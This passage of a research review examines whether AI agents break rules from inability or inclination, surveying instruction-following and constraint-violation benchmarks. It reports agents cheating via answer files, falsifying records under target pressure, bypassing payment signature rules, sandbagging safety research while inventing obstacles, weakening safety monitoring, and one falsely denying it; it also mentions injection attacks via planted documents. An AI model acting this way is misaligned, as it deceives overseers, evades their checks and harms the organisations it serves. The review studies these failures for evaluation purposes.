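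The two findings are compatible because one compares systems and the other compares tasks within a system. Taller children in a primary school know more words because they are older, but among children of the same age, height barely predicts vocabulary. In ANCHOR, a system's general strength plays the role of age. Suppose one system solves 40% of tasks and fully complies on 12%, while a weaker one solves 20% and fully complies on 2%. The two scores rise together even if each system is as likely to comply fully on tasks it fails as on tasks it solves.

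Zhu and colleagues also use different measures for the two comparisons. They compare systems by the share of items met, but use the strict pass rate for comparisons within a system. This explains little of the contrast, because the strict rate also gives a rank correlation of about 0.84 across the 19 configurations. The low strict rate does limit how large the difference within a system can be. But 1.7 points is still small, because if every fully compliant run had also solved its task, the average rate would have been about 18% on solved tasks and zero on failed ones.

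Other features of the test could hide part of a real connection. An agent that gives up early breaks few prohibitions, which raises compliance on failed tasks. Agent B, for example, broke no rule by leaving invoices unpaid. The judge's errors mostly average out over a system's 3,436 checklist items, but a single error can decide whether one task passes the strict test. Checklist length also matters. In Cline, the strict rate fell from 9.4% on tasks with the simplest sets of linked constraints to 2.7% on those with the most complex.

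The correlation across systems suggests that whatever makes one system better than another, such as its size or training, tends to improve both scores. That fits the view that instruction following is part of agency, although one cause can also improve two separate skills. Within systems the connection is weak, so a supervisor who knows only that an agent solved the task has learned almost nothing about whether it kept the rules. This is a good reason to score the two outcomes separately, but weaker evidence for two abilities. A translator can make grammatical mistakes in one paragraph and choose the wrong words in another, even though grammar and vocabulary are both part of the ability to translate.

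How closely the two outcomes are connected also depends on how much the rules affect the result. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions in which Claude Code had to begin every function with a fixed comment, which has no effect on whether the code works. Following this rule had a correlation of only 0.10 with passing the tests, and the correlation disappeared once McMillan controlled for the task.

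*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) instead tested procedures that lead to the answer. For example, an agent may have to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and then combine the results. Compliance and correct answers correlated at about 0.60 across 84 combinations of model and procedure. Programs did all the scoring, so errors by a model judge can't have weakened the correlation. ANCHOR contains both rules that help an agent complete the task, such as reproducing a bug it has to fix, and rules that don't, such as writing the report in Chinese.

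A joint testing exercise seems to contradict ANCHOR, but it defined adherence as following instructions and completing tasks as expected, so success raised the score by definition. The exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), compared two models on cybersecurity tasks. Adherence typically exceeded 85% on successful runs. On failed runs, it was 20–45% for one model and 50–70% for the other under most prompts.

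### Changing the harness or the place of a rule

Changing the software around a model can change its compliance while barely changing how many tasks it completes. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 37.4% of ANCHOR's tasks in OpenCode and 37.7% in Cline, but it met 67.9% of the checklist items in OpenCode and 62.9% in Cline. GPT-5.4-Mini dropped on both measures, from 58.5% to 30.8% of checklist items and from 30.6% to 22.3% of tasks.

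These differences also cast doubt on the explanations Zhu and colleagues give for individual failures. They had a language model sort 20,726 failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent hadn't noticed, 21.9% to constraints the agent had given lower priority than something else, 6.9% to interference from the harness and 5.2% to a lack of capability. The 6.9% clearly understates the harness's effect, since its prompts and tools can affect whether a model notices a constraint. The 5.2% is probably also too low, since keeping track of a constraint is itself an ability on most accounts. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the labels as causes.

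*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models followed the instructions that harnesses deliver, using 217 coding tasks in three harnesses. The rules came from system prompts, users' requests, project files, tool descriptions, the agent's saved memory, and skills (packages of instructions for a particular kind of work). Each task had about 33 yes-or-no checks. The models passed 80–86% of the checks but passed every check on only 10–28% of the tasks.

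Ding and colleagues describe this as a gap between solving a task and complying with the rules. However, both figures come from the same checklist, and their main results include no separate score for whether the code worked. The gap mostly reflects how hard it is to pass 33 checks at once. It would be wider if failures didn't cluster in certain tasks, as they do in AgentIF. Several of the team work at MiniMax, whose M2.1 model ranked second, but the three judge models came from other companies.

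Ding and colleagues also gave four models a list of the checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks on which the models passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. This suggests that the models were able to pass some of the checks they had failed, although the feedback also turned standing rules into explicit requests from the user.

The source of a rule also affected compliance. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 58% of the tasks built around skills and MiniMax-M2.1 on 12%, while models generally did better with rules stored in memory. In a separate set of 32 tasks, Ding and colleagues made two sources contradict each other. When the system prompt contradicted a project file, every model followed the system prompt more often, in 61–94% of cases. When the user contradicted the system prompt, four models followed the user more often and four followed the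 system prompt more often.

*Harness-IF* tested a similar question by swapping the places of two conflicting rules, so that neither benefited from a fixed place. Across 916 runs with nine older models, rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message won about equally often, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order, and the tie between system prompts and project files differs from what Ding and colleagues found. The place of a rule probably matters, but researchers don't yet have a reliable ranking.

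A rule's position within a file seems to matter much less. McMillan put the rule about the comment at five different places in a 250-line file, and compliance stayed between 62% and 68%. Compliance varied far more by task, from 45% to 84%.

These results fit the step in policy-following where an agent decides how much authority each source of instructions has. A model that obeys a rule in the system prompt but ignores the same rule in a skill description understands the rule and can follow it. It gives the two sources different weights, and an agent's ability to reach a goal doesn't obviously depend on which weights it uses.

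*Harness-IF* also raises a problem for ANCHOR's correlation across systems, because a model may keep a rule it would have kept without being told. A strong programmer, for example, runs the tests and keeps changes small without being told to. Its researchers ran the tasks without the rules to see what models do by default, and found that models' scores dropped by 3.6 to 7.4 points on rules that went against those defaults. The scores depend heavily on the judge, since a second judge model agreed with only 62% of the verdicts compared. Zhu and colleagues didn't score the constraints on runs where agents hadn't received them, so part of the 0.91 correlation may come from good habits rather than from following instructions.

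### When one test is too easy

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) scores goal completion and instruction following separately. The study generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 published skills and ran them in 19 configurations of model and harness, with and without the skill. One skill, for example, instructs agents to use a new command for a website that hosts AI models. The task is to repair a script that uses the old command, and it doesn't specify which command to use. The criteria for goal completion include whether the script downloads the right files, and those for instruction following include whether the old command is gone.

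Scores out of 100 for six of the 19 configurations:

| Model | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Goal, without skill | Goal, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 95.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
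| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.3 | 57.3 | 78.5 | 84.3 |

With the skill, most models scored near the maximum on goal completion but from 57 to 88 on instruction following. Two small Nvidia Nemotron models did much worse on both. Opus 4.8 scored 59.8 on instruction following without ever seeing the instructions, which shows how much good habits can contribute to a compliance score.

Everyone on the study's team works at Tessl, whose registry supplied the skills, so the company has an interest in finding that skills change how agents behave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone judged every run, including its own. The agents knew in advance that a relevant skill was available, so the study doesn't measure whether they would have found it themselves.

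One objection to results like these is that any two abilities will look separate if one test is nearly at its ceiling and the other isn't. Once almost every model scores above 90 on goals, the scores differ little, but a harder test of the same ability would still spread the models out.

The statistical model of test-taking from the start of this report, σ(a(θ − b)), makes the objection precise. Suppose a single ability θ determines both scores, a is 1, and the instruction criteria are harder than the goal criteria by 1.7 units of b, a value chosen to fit the data. Opus 4.8's goal score of 97.5 then implies an instruction score of about 88, and it scored 88.0. MiniMax 2.7's goal score of 89.2 implies 60, and it scored 59.0. For all seventeen configurations outside the Nemotron family, the prediction is within eight points of the actual score. The two scores also rank the 19 configurations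 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Having the same judge for both scores may have strengthened the agreement, but the Tessl results are largely what a single ability would produce.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues accept that their goal test is too easy to separate the best models. They suggest that their method needs more computation to generate difficult tasks, and that wholly synthetic tasks may no longer be hard enough to challenge current models.

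Kimi K2.6 fits the single-ability account less well. Without skills, it scored within about half a point of Sonnet 4.6 on both measures in the same harness. With skills, Sonnet 4.6 gained 37 points on instructions and Kimi K2.6 only 11. That looks like a difference in the ability to follow instructions between two models that were otherwise equally good at the work. But Shaposhnikov and colleagues think that Kimi K2.6 didn't use the skills' content, and if it never read the instructions properly, its smaller gain doesn't show that it can't follow them.

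ANCHOR is a better test of the objection because its completion scores, from 18.7% to 43.6%, are far from the ceiling. The share of checklist items met, from 30.8% to 69.0%, also leaves room in both directions. The two scores still rank the systems in much the same order, so removing the ceiling doesn't make instruction following an independent ability. But systems that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ a great deal in how well they keep to the constraints. In Cline, GLM-5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus solved 33.2% and 32.1% of the tasks, but they met 60.6% and 45.0% of the checklist items. Saturation can't explain this gap, because both systems failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

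## Knowing a rule and breaking it: lack of ability or lack of inclination

GLM-5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus solved about the same share of ANCHOR's tasks, but GLM-5 followed far more of the constraints. Qwen-3.5-Plus may be worse at keeping track of constraints. Or it may track them just as well but give them less weight when they make a task harder, which is how the disposition view explains most failures of this kind.

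Suppose Agent A's log shows that it read the clause about new vendors, identified the vendor as new, noted that nobody had phoned and then paid both invoices. At that point it needed no further skill to follow the rule, because it only had to leave the two invoices unpaid. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, an agent has the capability to hold invoices if it holds them whenever it aims to. Agent A was instead trying to empty the queue by five o'clock, and better planning might only have helped it pay the new vendor sooner.

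The log records what Agent A did, but the definition depends on what it would have done with a different aim. To find that out, researchers have to create a situation in which it has that aim and run it again.

### What a change of conditions can show

The experiment keeps the task, the tools and the rule the same and changes something that gives the agent no new skill, such as the pressure to finish, the wording of the request or the presence of a reminder. If the violations disappear, the agent was able to follow the rule all along. AI developers call such changes elicitation when they use them to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default.

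Inability can explain no more of an agent's rule-breaking than the lowest failure rate found under any condition researchers have tried. Something else must explain any failures above that rate under ordinary conditions. For example, if Agent A ordinarily works to a five o'clock deadline and pays unchecked vendors in 40% of runs, but does so in only 5% without the deadline, inability accounts for at most 5 of the 40 points and something else for at least 35. A high minimum failure rate proves much less, because the agent may fail less often under a condition nobody has tried.

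The calculation goes wrong if the change makes the rule easier to apply or supplies something the agent lacked. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents with jobs such as restoring a company's online service never violated their constraints when compaction kept those constraints in the record, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out. Restoring the missing constraint, with the task and environment unchanged, prevented the violation. These agents were willing and able to keep the rule but no longer had it. A good experiment on inclination therefore also has to establish that the agent knew the rule when it acted.

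### Pressure to finish

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varies only how hard the software pushes an agent to complete its work. It uses three tasks in which the agent can't carry out the user's instruction without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent has to bring a store of records under its size limit, but deleting everything the rules allow still leaves the store too large. The remaining records are under a legal hold, so the agent should stop and report the problem. To push the agent, the software includes a sentence telling it to see the task through and sends it back to work, up to six times, whenever it tries to stop early.

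With the push, violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs across four models. Lee and colleagues then kept the push on and added a simulated user, who spoke whenever the agent finished a step. The user never mentioned the rule or the task. These are the shares of runs with a violation, in per cent:

| Condition | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added push, no user | 38.9 | 0.0 |
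| Push, no user | 68.8 | 27.1 |
| Push, silent user | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Push, user who agrees to everything | 48.6 | 6.2 |
| Push, user who expresses trust | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| Push, user who asks for reasons | 41.7 | 2.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is the clearest case for the disposition view. It never broke a rule without the push, so f* is zero and inability explains none of the 27.1%. The open-weight models are harder to interpret. They broke rules at least 38.9% of the time in every condition, so they may partly lack the ability to follow them. But even the ordinary condition applied some pressure, because the harness told every model to keep working until the task was complete.

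When the user asked "are you confident in what you just did? Why?", most of the effect of the push disappeared, even though the question contained no information about the rule. An agent that behaves well only when asked to justify itself presumably has the ability to behave well.

The push also raised the share of runs that produced a valid solution on ten hard optimization problems from 60.0% to 78.9%, mainly because the agents checked their work more. Something close to persistence is valued in most accounts of agency, but here it improved results on one kind of task and increased rule-breaking on another. This is a problem for a simple version of the part-of-agency view, in which the components of agency should improve together. Defenders of the view can answer that agency also includes knowing when to stop, and that persistence without it is a defect.

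*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment by the same team, checked whether agents knew the rules they broke. It ran 12 open models on 97 scenarios in seven fictional organizations, for a total of 13,968 runs. As before, an agent could fully reach the goal only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own instruction. Without a push to finish, agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in the document and in 4.7% when the user stated it. With the push, the rates were 43.6% and 8.5%.

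The agents had mostly seen the rule. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules with the push, the relevant section had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. According to a language model that reviewed a sample of the records, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 such violations. In one task, which resembles the invoice case, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one, and the payment tool had an exception for payments that a bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice and reported the missing signature. After the second message sending it back to work, it noted what the exception was for and used it to release the money anyway. When the user had stated the same rule, the same model held the payment through all six messages.

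Moving the rule from the document to the user's instruction makes the task a little easier, because the instruction also names the items that the rule covers. An agent that reads the rule in a document has to work out which items it covers. This could explain part of the drop from 43.6% to 8.5%, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because so many agents had written the rule down.

The averages also obscure a split between developers. Without the push, the six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta broke document rules in 50–66% of runs, and the six from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 0.5–6.2%. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B are about the same size but fall on opposite sides, so a gap this wide seems to come more from how the developers trained the models than from what the models can do. But a low rate isn't always to a model's credit. Lee and colleagues included versions of the tasks that allowed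 the otherwise forbidden action, and gpt-oss-20b took it least often. It frequently used no work tools at all, so some of its compliance came from not doing the task.

### Pressure to hit a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, the best-known test of rule-breaking under performance pressure. Each of its 40 simulated workplace scenarios gives the agent a role, a set of ethical or legal constraints and a target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite fifty, but only thirty qualify. It can report the shortfall or tamper with the records.

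Every scenario has two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only states what depends on reaching it. A panel of four language models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. No person checked the scores. Violation rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

The two wordings can be compared directly across 473 pairs of runs. Of these, 284 had no violation and 109 had a violation under both wordings. In the other 80, the outcome changed with the wording, with 50 violations only under the order and 30 only under the softer version. Those 80 are 42% of the pairs that contained any violation. The 109 pairs with two violations don't show an inability to follow the rule, because both wordings apply pressure.

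Changing the setting had a much larger effect. In two scenarios, the agent has to analyze experimental data, check whether the results pass a statistical threshold and write a report. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The scenarios may differ in other ways too, but a model that honestly reports a disappointing number in one has the skill to do so in the other.

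Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge the records of its own runs. The 11 models that committed violations rated 247 of the 298 (83%) as unethical, with rates for individual models ranging from 61% to 96%. Li and colleagues call this deliberative misalignment, meaning that the model recognizes the wrong but does it anyway. This term is a little too strong. The models made these judgments afterwards, with the complete record and a scoring guide in front of them, so they may have noticed violations that they missed while acting, as people notice mistakes when they reread their writing.

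How a model is asked about its conduct also seems to matter. Britain's AI Security Institute ran security tests in which five leading models all took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model may judge a record more strictly when acting as a judge than when questioned about its own conduct.

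Another ODCV-Bench result favors the disposition view. Li and colleagues ran older models from nine product families on the same scenarios. The violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. It fell in five families, though chance could explain each drop. If GPT-5.5 is a more able agent than GPT-5.1 but follows the rules less often, something other than ability must also be changing.

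### Unwritten rules and ignored procedures

Agents should respect many expectations that don't appear in any policy. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematics to board games, in which the context implied that the agent should do its own work. Each environment also contained a way to cheat, such as a file with the answers. Finding the file didn't count as cheating, but opening it to get the answers did. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, deliberately left the prohibition unwritten in most cases because they thought stating it would turn the test into one of instruction following and hint that somebody was checking.

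Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a sentence asking for the agent's own work often cut the rate substantially, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked the agent to demonstrate skill against other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess algorithms. Changing the harness raised Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate from 41.6% to 96.6%.

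These swings are what one would expect if agents broke rules mainly from inclination, but that inclination can't be a single trait, since Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office tasks and in 2% of the board games. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the study, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers had made models "extremely rabid instruction followers, almost to a fault sometimes". If that is right, agents follow an explicit rule largely because it is an instruction, and they do worse where they have to infer what the person wanted.

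Cheating also takes some skill, so a weak agent that never finds an opportunity to cheat will appear honest. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities than current models, and they cheated less often even when they found one.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a job, rather than what to produce. In the main experiment, a user asked the model to open each file individually and not to use scripts or helper agents. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, complied in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times, then processed the files in one batch anyway. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to 75%, so inability can explain at most a quarter of the failures.

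Shin also varied the shortcut's accuracy, which made no difference, so the models weren't choosing it because it gave better results. The models complied 97% of the time when told to keep an audit trail and 4% of the time when told to mask personal data. Shin argues that training rewards what a model writes without checking what it did, so the model learns to promise a procedure but gains nothing by carrying it out. The models are now old and the study has a single author, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

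A short round of fine-tuning (further training on examples) got the model to choose the tool it had been asked to use, but not to complete the procedure. Its choice of tool changed as easily as we would expect if it had lacked only the inclination. Working through every file to the end may have required something that the examples didn't supply.

### Two disclosures by OpenAI

Experiments in artificial workplaces don't show whether the same thing happens in real work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports an unusually clean comparison from the company's own research. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles on some safety projects. The company then compared performance on matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the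 graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

Since the tasks were matched, inability evidently doesn't explain the six-point difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about work such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks that refusing openly would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, but the model broke the instruction by accepting the work and quietly doing it badly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

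The other disclosure is harder to classify. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Misjudging what an instruction permits is a failure to interpret it, and agents in *The Troy Moment* made a similar mistake about who could lift a rule. But one of the OpenAI agents falsely denied what it had done, which would be unexpected after an honest misreading. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation. If the company that trained the agents can't tell inability from inclination with all its records, an outsider is unlikely to do so from Agent A's payment log.

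### Stating a rule and applying it

When an agent has stated a rule, several of these studies infer that it could have followed the rule. Critics of the disposition view reject this inference. A learner driver can recite the rule about checking the mirror and still forget to check it in traffic. People with goal neglect can likewise repeat the instruction they have just failed to follow.

REDAgentBench (2026), a security benchmark from Alibaba Cloud and three universities, gives some idea of how often agents state a rule and then break it. It ran 1,661 attacks on agents with access to files, email, a browser and banking services, and counted only violations it could confirm from the services' own logs. For one model, Qwen-plus, the researchers examined what the agent had written before each of 2,846 confirmed violations. It had stated the rule in 510 of them (18%), and in 156 it had also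 acknowledged that the step was forbidden. A second Alibaba model made these judgments, and nobody has repeated the analysis on other companies' models.

In the other 82% of cases, there is no evidence that the agent had the rule in mind. How often it had stated the rule before breaking it depended heavily on the type of attack. It had done so before about half the violations that followed from planted data or documents, but before fewer than 2% of those in which the attacker openly asked for something forbidden. So the agent usually acted in line with the rule it had stated unless it had to decide whether to trust a source. Judging sources is part of following a policy, and an agent that misjudges one may sincerely conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

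The researchers then replayed selected cases and repeated the relevant rule just before the harmful action. Confirmed violations fell from 88% to 14%, while neutral text of the same length had almost no effect. The agent had already stated the rule, so the reminder gave it no new information, and a defender of the disposition view can say that the agent was always able to comply. But the reminder also helped the agent apply the rule at the right moment, and a student who can solve a problem only when a teacher points out the next step hasn't fully mastered it.

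Models sometimes play badly under stated chess rules that they have no obvious incentive to break. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a variant in which a capture also destroys the capturing piece and most of the pieces around it. They put the variant's rules in the system prompt and chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is terrible in the variant. The models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning probability in the variant as in ordinary chess. In some games the agent worked out that a move was bad under the stated rules and then played it.

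An agent gains nothing by losing at chess, so this looks like a failure to act on its own conclusion. In a similar case from CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step. The chess result shows that models also contradict their own reasoning when they have nothing to gain, so this breach may not have been deliberate, even though it looks that way on its own.

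*Evaluating and Mitigating the Safety Awareness-Execution Gaps of LM Agents*, by Tang, Li and colleagues, reports a related gap. Models often answered correctly when asked whether a command was dangerous, but when working as agents, they were likely to miss the same danger during a task or to run such a command themselves. An agent that misses the danger has failed to apply what it knows, and a test that only asks questions would not reveal that failure.

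*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange medical care on a patient's behalf, found that runs with violations were longer, the opposite of what one would expect if agents broke rules to save themselves work. Among runs that achieved everything the patient needed, those that broke a rule about permission took 80 steps, compared with 56 for the others. In 75 comparisons of the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was shorter only a third of the time. The agents had read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still contained a breach, such as booking an appointment without the patient's permission. One would expect a lack of skill to show in long runs with many things to keep track of. The comparison is observational, however, so the breaches may have made the runs longer.

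### Self-control as an ability

An agent that knows a rule, notices that it applies and breaks it anyway may still lack an ability, if self-control is one. Psychologists test self-control by asking people to press a key at one signal and hold back at another, and they score the results much as they score memory. The law also separates knowing a rule from being able to keep it. The American Law Institute's 1962 model criminal code excuses defendants who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack substantial capacity either to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to conform their conduct to the law.

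Bratman's theory of planning supports the same conclusion. A plan is useful only if the planner can stick to it when something more attractive comes along, so anyone who counts planning as part of agency has a reason to count this kind of restraint too. People often fail to stick to their plans. Shin cites social-psychological studies that found a gap of about 47% between what people intend and what they do.

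The comparison with people only works when the agent has adopted the rule as its own aim. Someone who resolves not to drink and then drinks has failed at self-control, but someone who drinks without having made that resolution has not. The violations recorded in Unfinished-Bench mostly look like the second case. In 83% of the violations that the judge examined in runs with the push, the agent justified overriding the rule by pointing to the user's goal. It had weighed the rule against the request, which Raz says people shouldn't do with a legitimate directive, and had given priority to the request. Claude Opus 5's broken resolution about the colleague's file is closer to weak self-control. Neither reading is certain, because a written justification may not be the real cause of an action.

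### Inclinations that are hard to change

For a company choosing an agent, the distinction may make no practical difference. If an agent pays unchecked vendors under every prompt and setting the company can try, the company can't use it for the job, whatever the cause. Harding and Sharadin's definition is also hard to apply here, because the claim that a system would succeed if it tried has little content when nobody can find a condition under which it succeeds.

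A model's inclination to break a rule can look like a lack of ability until someone finds a remedy that works. Lee and colleagues tried instructing the agent to keep a running file of its decisions and the basis for each one. Across the three models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%. But gpt-oss-20b stayed at 54.2%, although it kept the file in all 48 runs. Anyone who had tried only this remedy could have concluded that the model lacked the ability to comply, yet its violations fell to 39.6% when a user asked for reasons.

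Why an agent breaks a rule still matters for predicting how it will behave in a new setting. An agent that adds up invoices correctly in a quiet week will probably add them up correctly on the last day of the quarter. Compliance carries over less well if agents can manipulate data in two-thirds of runs for a journal and in one run in twenty for a grant. A company that tests Agent A without a deadline learns how well it can follow the policy, but not whether it will phone a colleague with the new vendor's bank details when the deadline is an hour away.

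## Whether scores and training show one ability or two

Researchers can compare many models on many tests to see whether those that do well on long tasks also follow instructions well. They can then train a model on one of these and measure how its performance on the other changes. If both depend on a single ability, the scores should rise together across models, and training on one should improve the other.

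### Many scores, few hidden dimensions

Suppose two hundred pupils each take ten tests. Their marks in French and German will go together closely, and so will their marks in algebra and geometry. All ten will go together to some extent, because some pupils do well at most things. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce this pattern. With a single factor, the model is

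x = λθ + ε

where x is a pupil's score on a test (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), θ is the pupil's level on the factor, and ε is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The number λ is the test's loading, which shows how closely the test follows the factor. Its square is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. Multiplying the loadings of two tests gives the correlation the factor predicts between them. If French and German correlate more strongly than predicted, the analyst adds a second factor, which might represent skill with languages.

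Principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, builds weighted sums of the scores, called components. The first component captures as much of the total variation as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method mixes what the tests share with what belongs to one test alone, so a single erratic test can dominate a component. Factor analysis models only the shared part. With either method, the analyst must decide how many dimensions to keep. One common way to decide, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the dimensions that capture more variation than the random ones do.

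For AI systems, models take the place of pupils and benchmarks take the place of tests.

### Which tests the analyses included

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the institute's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component captured about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to science questions, mathematics, coding and puzzles. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

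Epoch AI's list of the benchmarks that carry most of the weight includes no dedicated test of instruction following or of working under a policy. The nearest is LiveBench, a composite that includes some instruction-following tasks, but its weight of 0.27 on the first component doesn't measure those tasks separately.

A more elaborate version of the index from the summer of 2026 uses four dimensions, one of which its makers call agentic capabilities. The tests that define it include SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) and the Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects). The four-dimensional version predicted held-out scores much better than a single dimension did. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs settled on the same four dimensions only after the makers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the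 last. None of the tests they use to name the dimensions measures instruction following.

The most useful analysis for this question does include such a test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. These are six of the ten loadings:

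| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variation the factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| IFBench | Instructions that a program can check | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent work at a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| τ-bench | Customer service under a company policy | 0.818 | 67% |
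| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.768 | 59% |

IFBench correlates with the general factor about as strongly as the two agent tests do. The factor predicts a correlation of about 0.72 (0.861 × 0.834) between IFBench and Terminal-Bench. At face value, this favors the view that one ability underlies both.

But that ability can't be agency, because the test that correlates most strongly with it is a set of multiple-choice science questions. If this factor showed that following instructions is part of agency, it would also show that answering organic chemistry questions is.

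The analysis also couldn't have found a separate instruction-following ability, even if one exists. A factor is something several tests share, and analysts usually want at least three tests of the same ability before they trust a factor. IFBench was the only instruction-following test of the ten. Agents in τ-bench also work under a policy, but the score doesn't separate following the policy from completing the task. Anything specific to following instructions would therefore be part of the 26% of IFBench's variation that the factor doesn't explain, mixed with measurement error.

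Maimon and colleagues analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, one of which they call "Instruction following & generation". None of the tasks requires an agent to work over many steps, so the analysis can't show how this factor relates to agency. The factor's name is imprecise. Two language models proposed the names based on the tasks with the highest loadings, and one task associated with this factor is TruthfulQA, where the main difficulty is not making things up. The method also assumes that the eight factors are uncorrelated, so their separateness is partly an assumption.

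The number of factors thus depends heavily on the tests and the stopping rule. Ten prominent benchmarks gave one factor, and 44 smaller tasks gave eight. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that adding an unusual test can change the result. Models' scores on a visual puzzle test, adapted from one psychologists use to measure fluid intelligence, correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, although the comparison covered just ten models.

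### Why scores rise together

Even two unrelated abilities would correlate across models if developers improved both at once. Suppose that completing long tasks and following instructions have nothing in common. Each score is the sum of two independent amounts: B, the developer's overall investment in data, computing power and better methods, and S, its effort on that ability alone. Across models, the correlation between the two scores is then

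r = var(B) / (var(B) + var(S))

If overall investment varies twice as much as specific effort (standard deviations of 2 and 1), r is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models of similar size and date, investment might vary only half as much as specific effort, which would lower r to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the abilities are equally unrelated in both cases.

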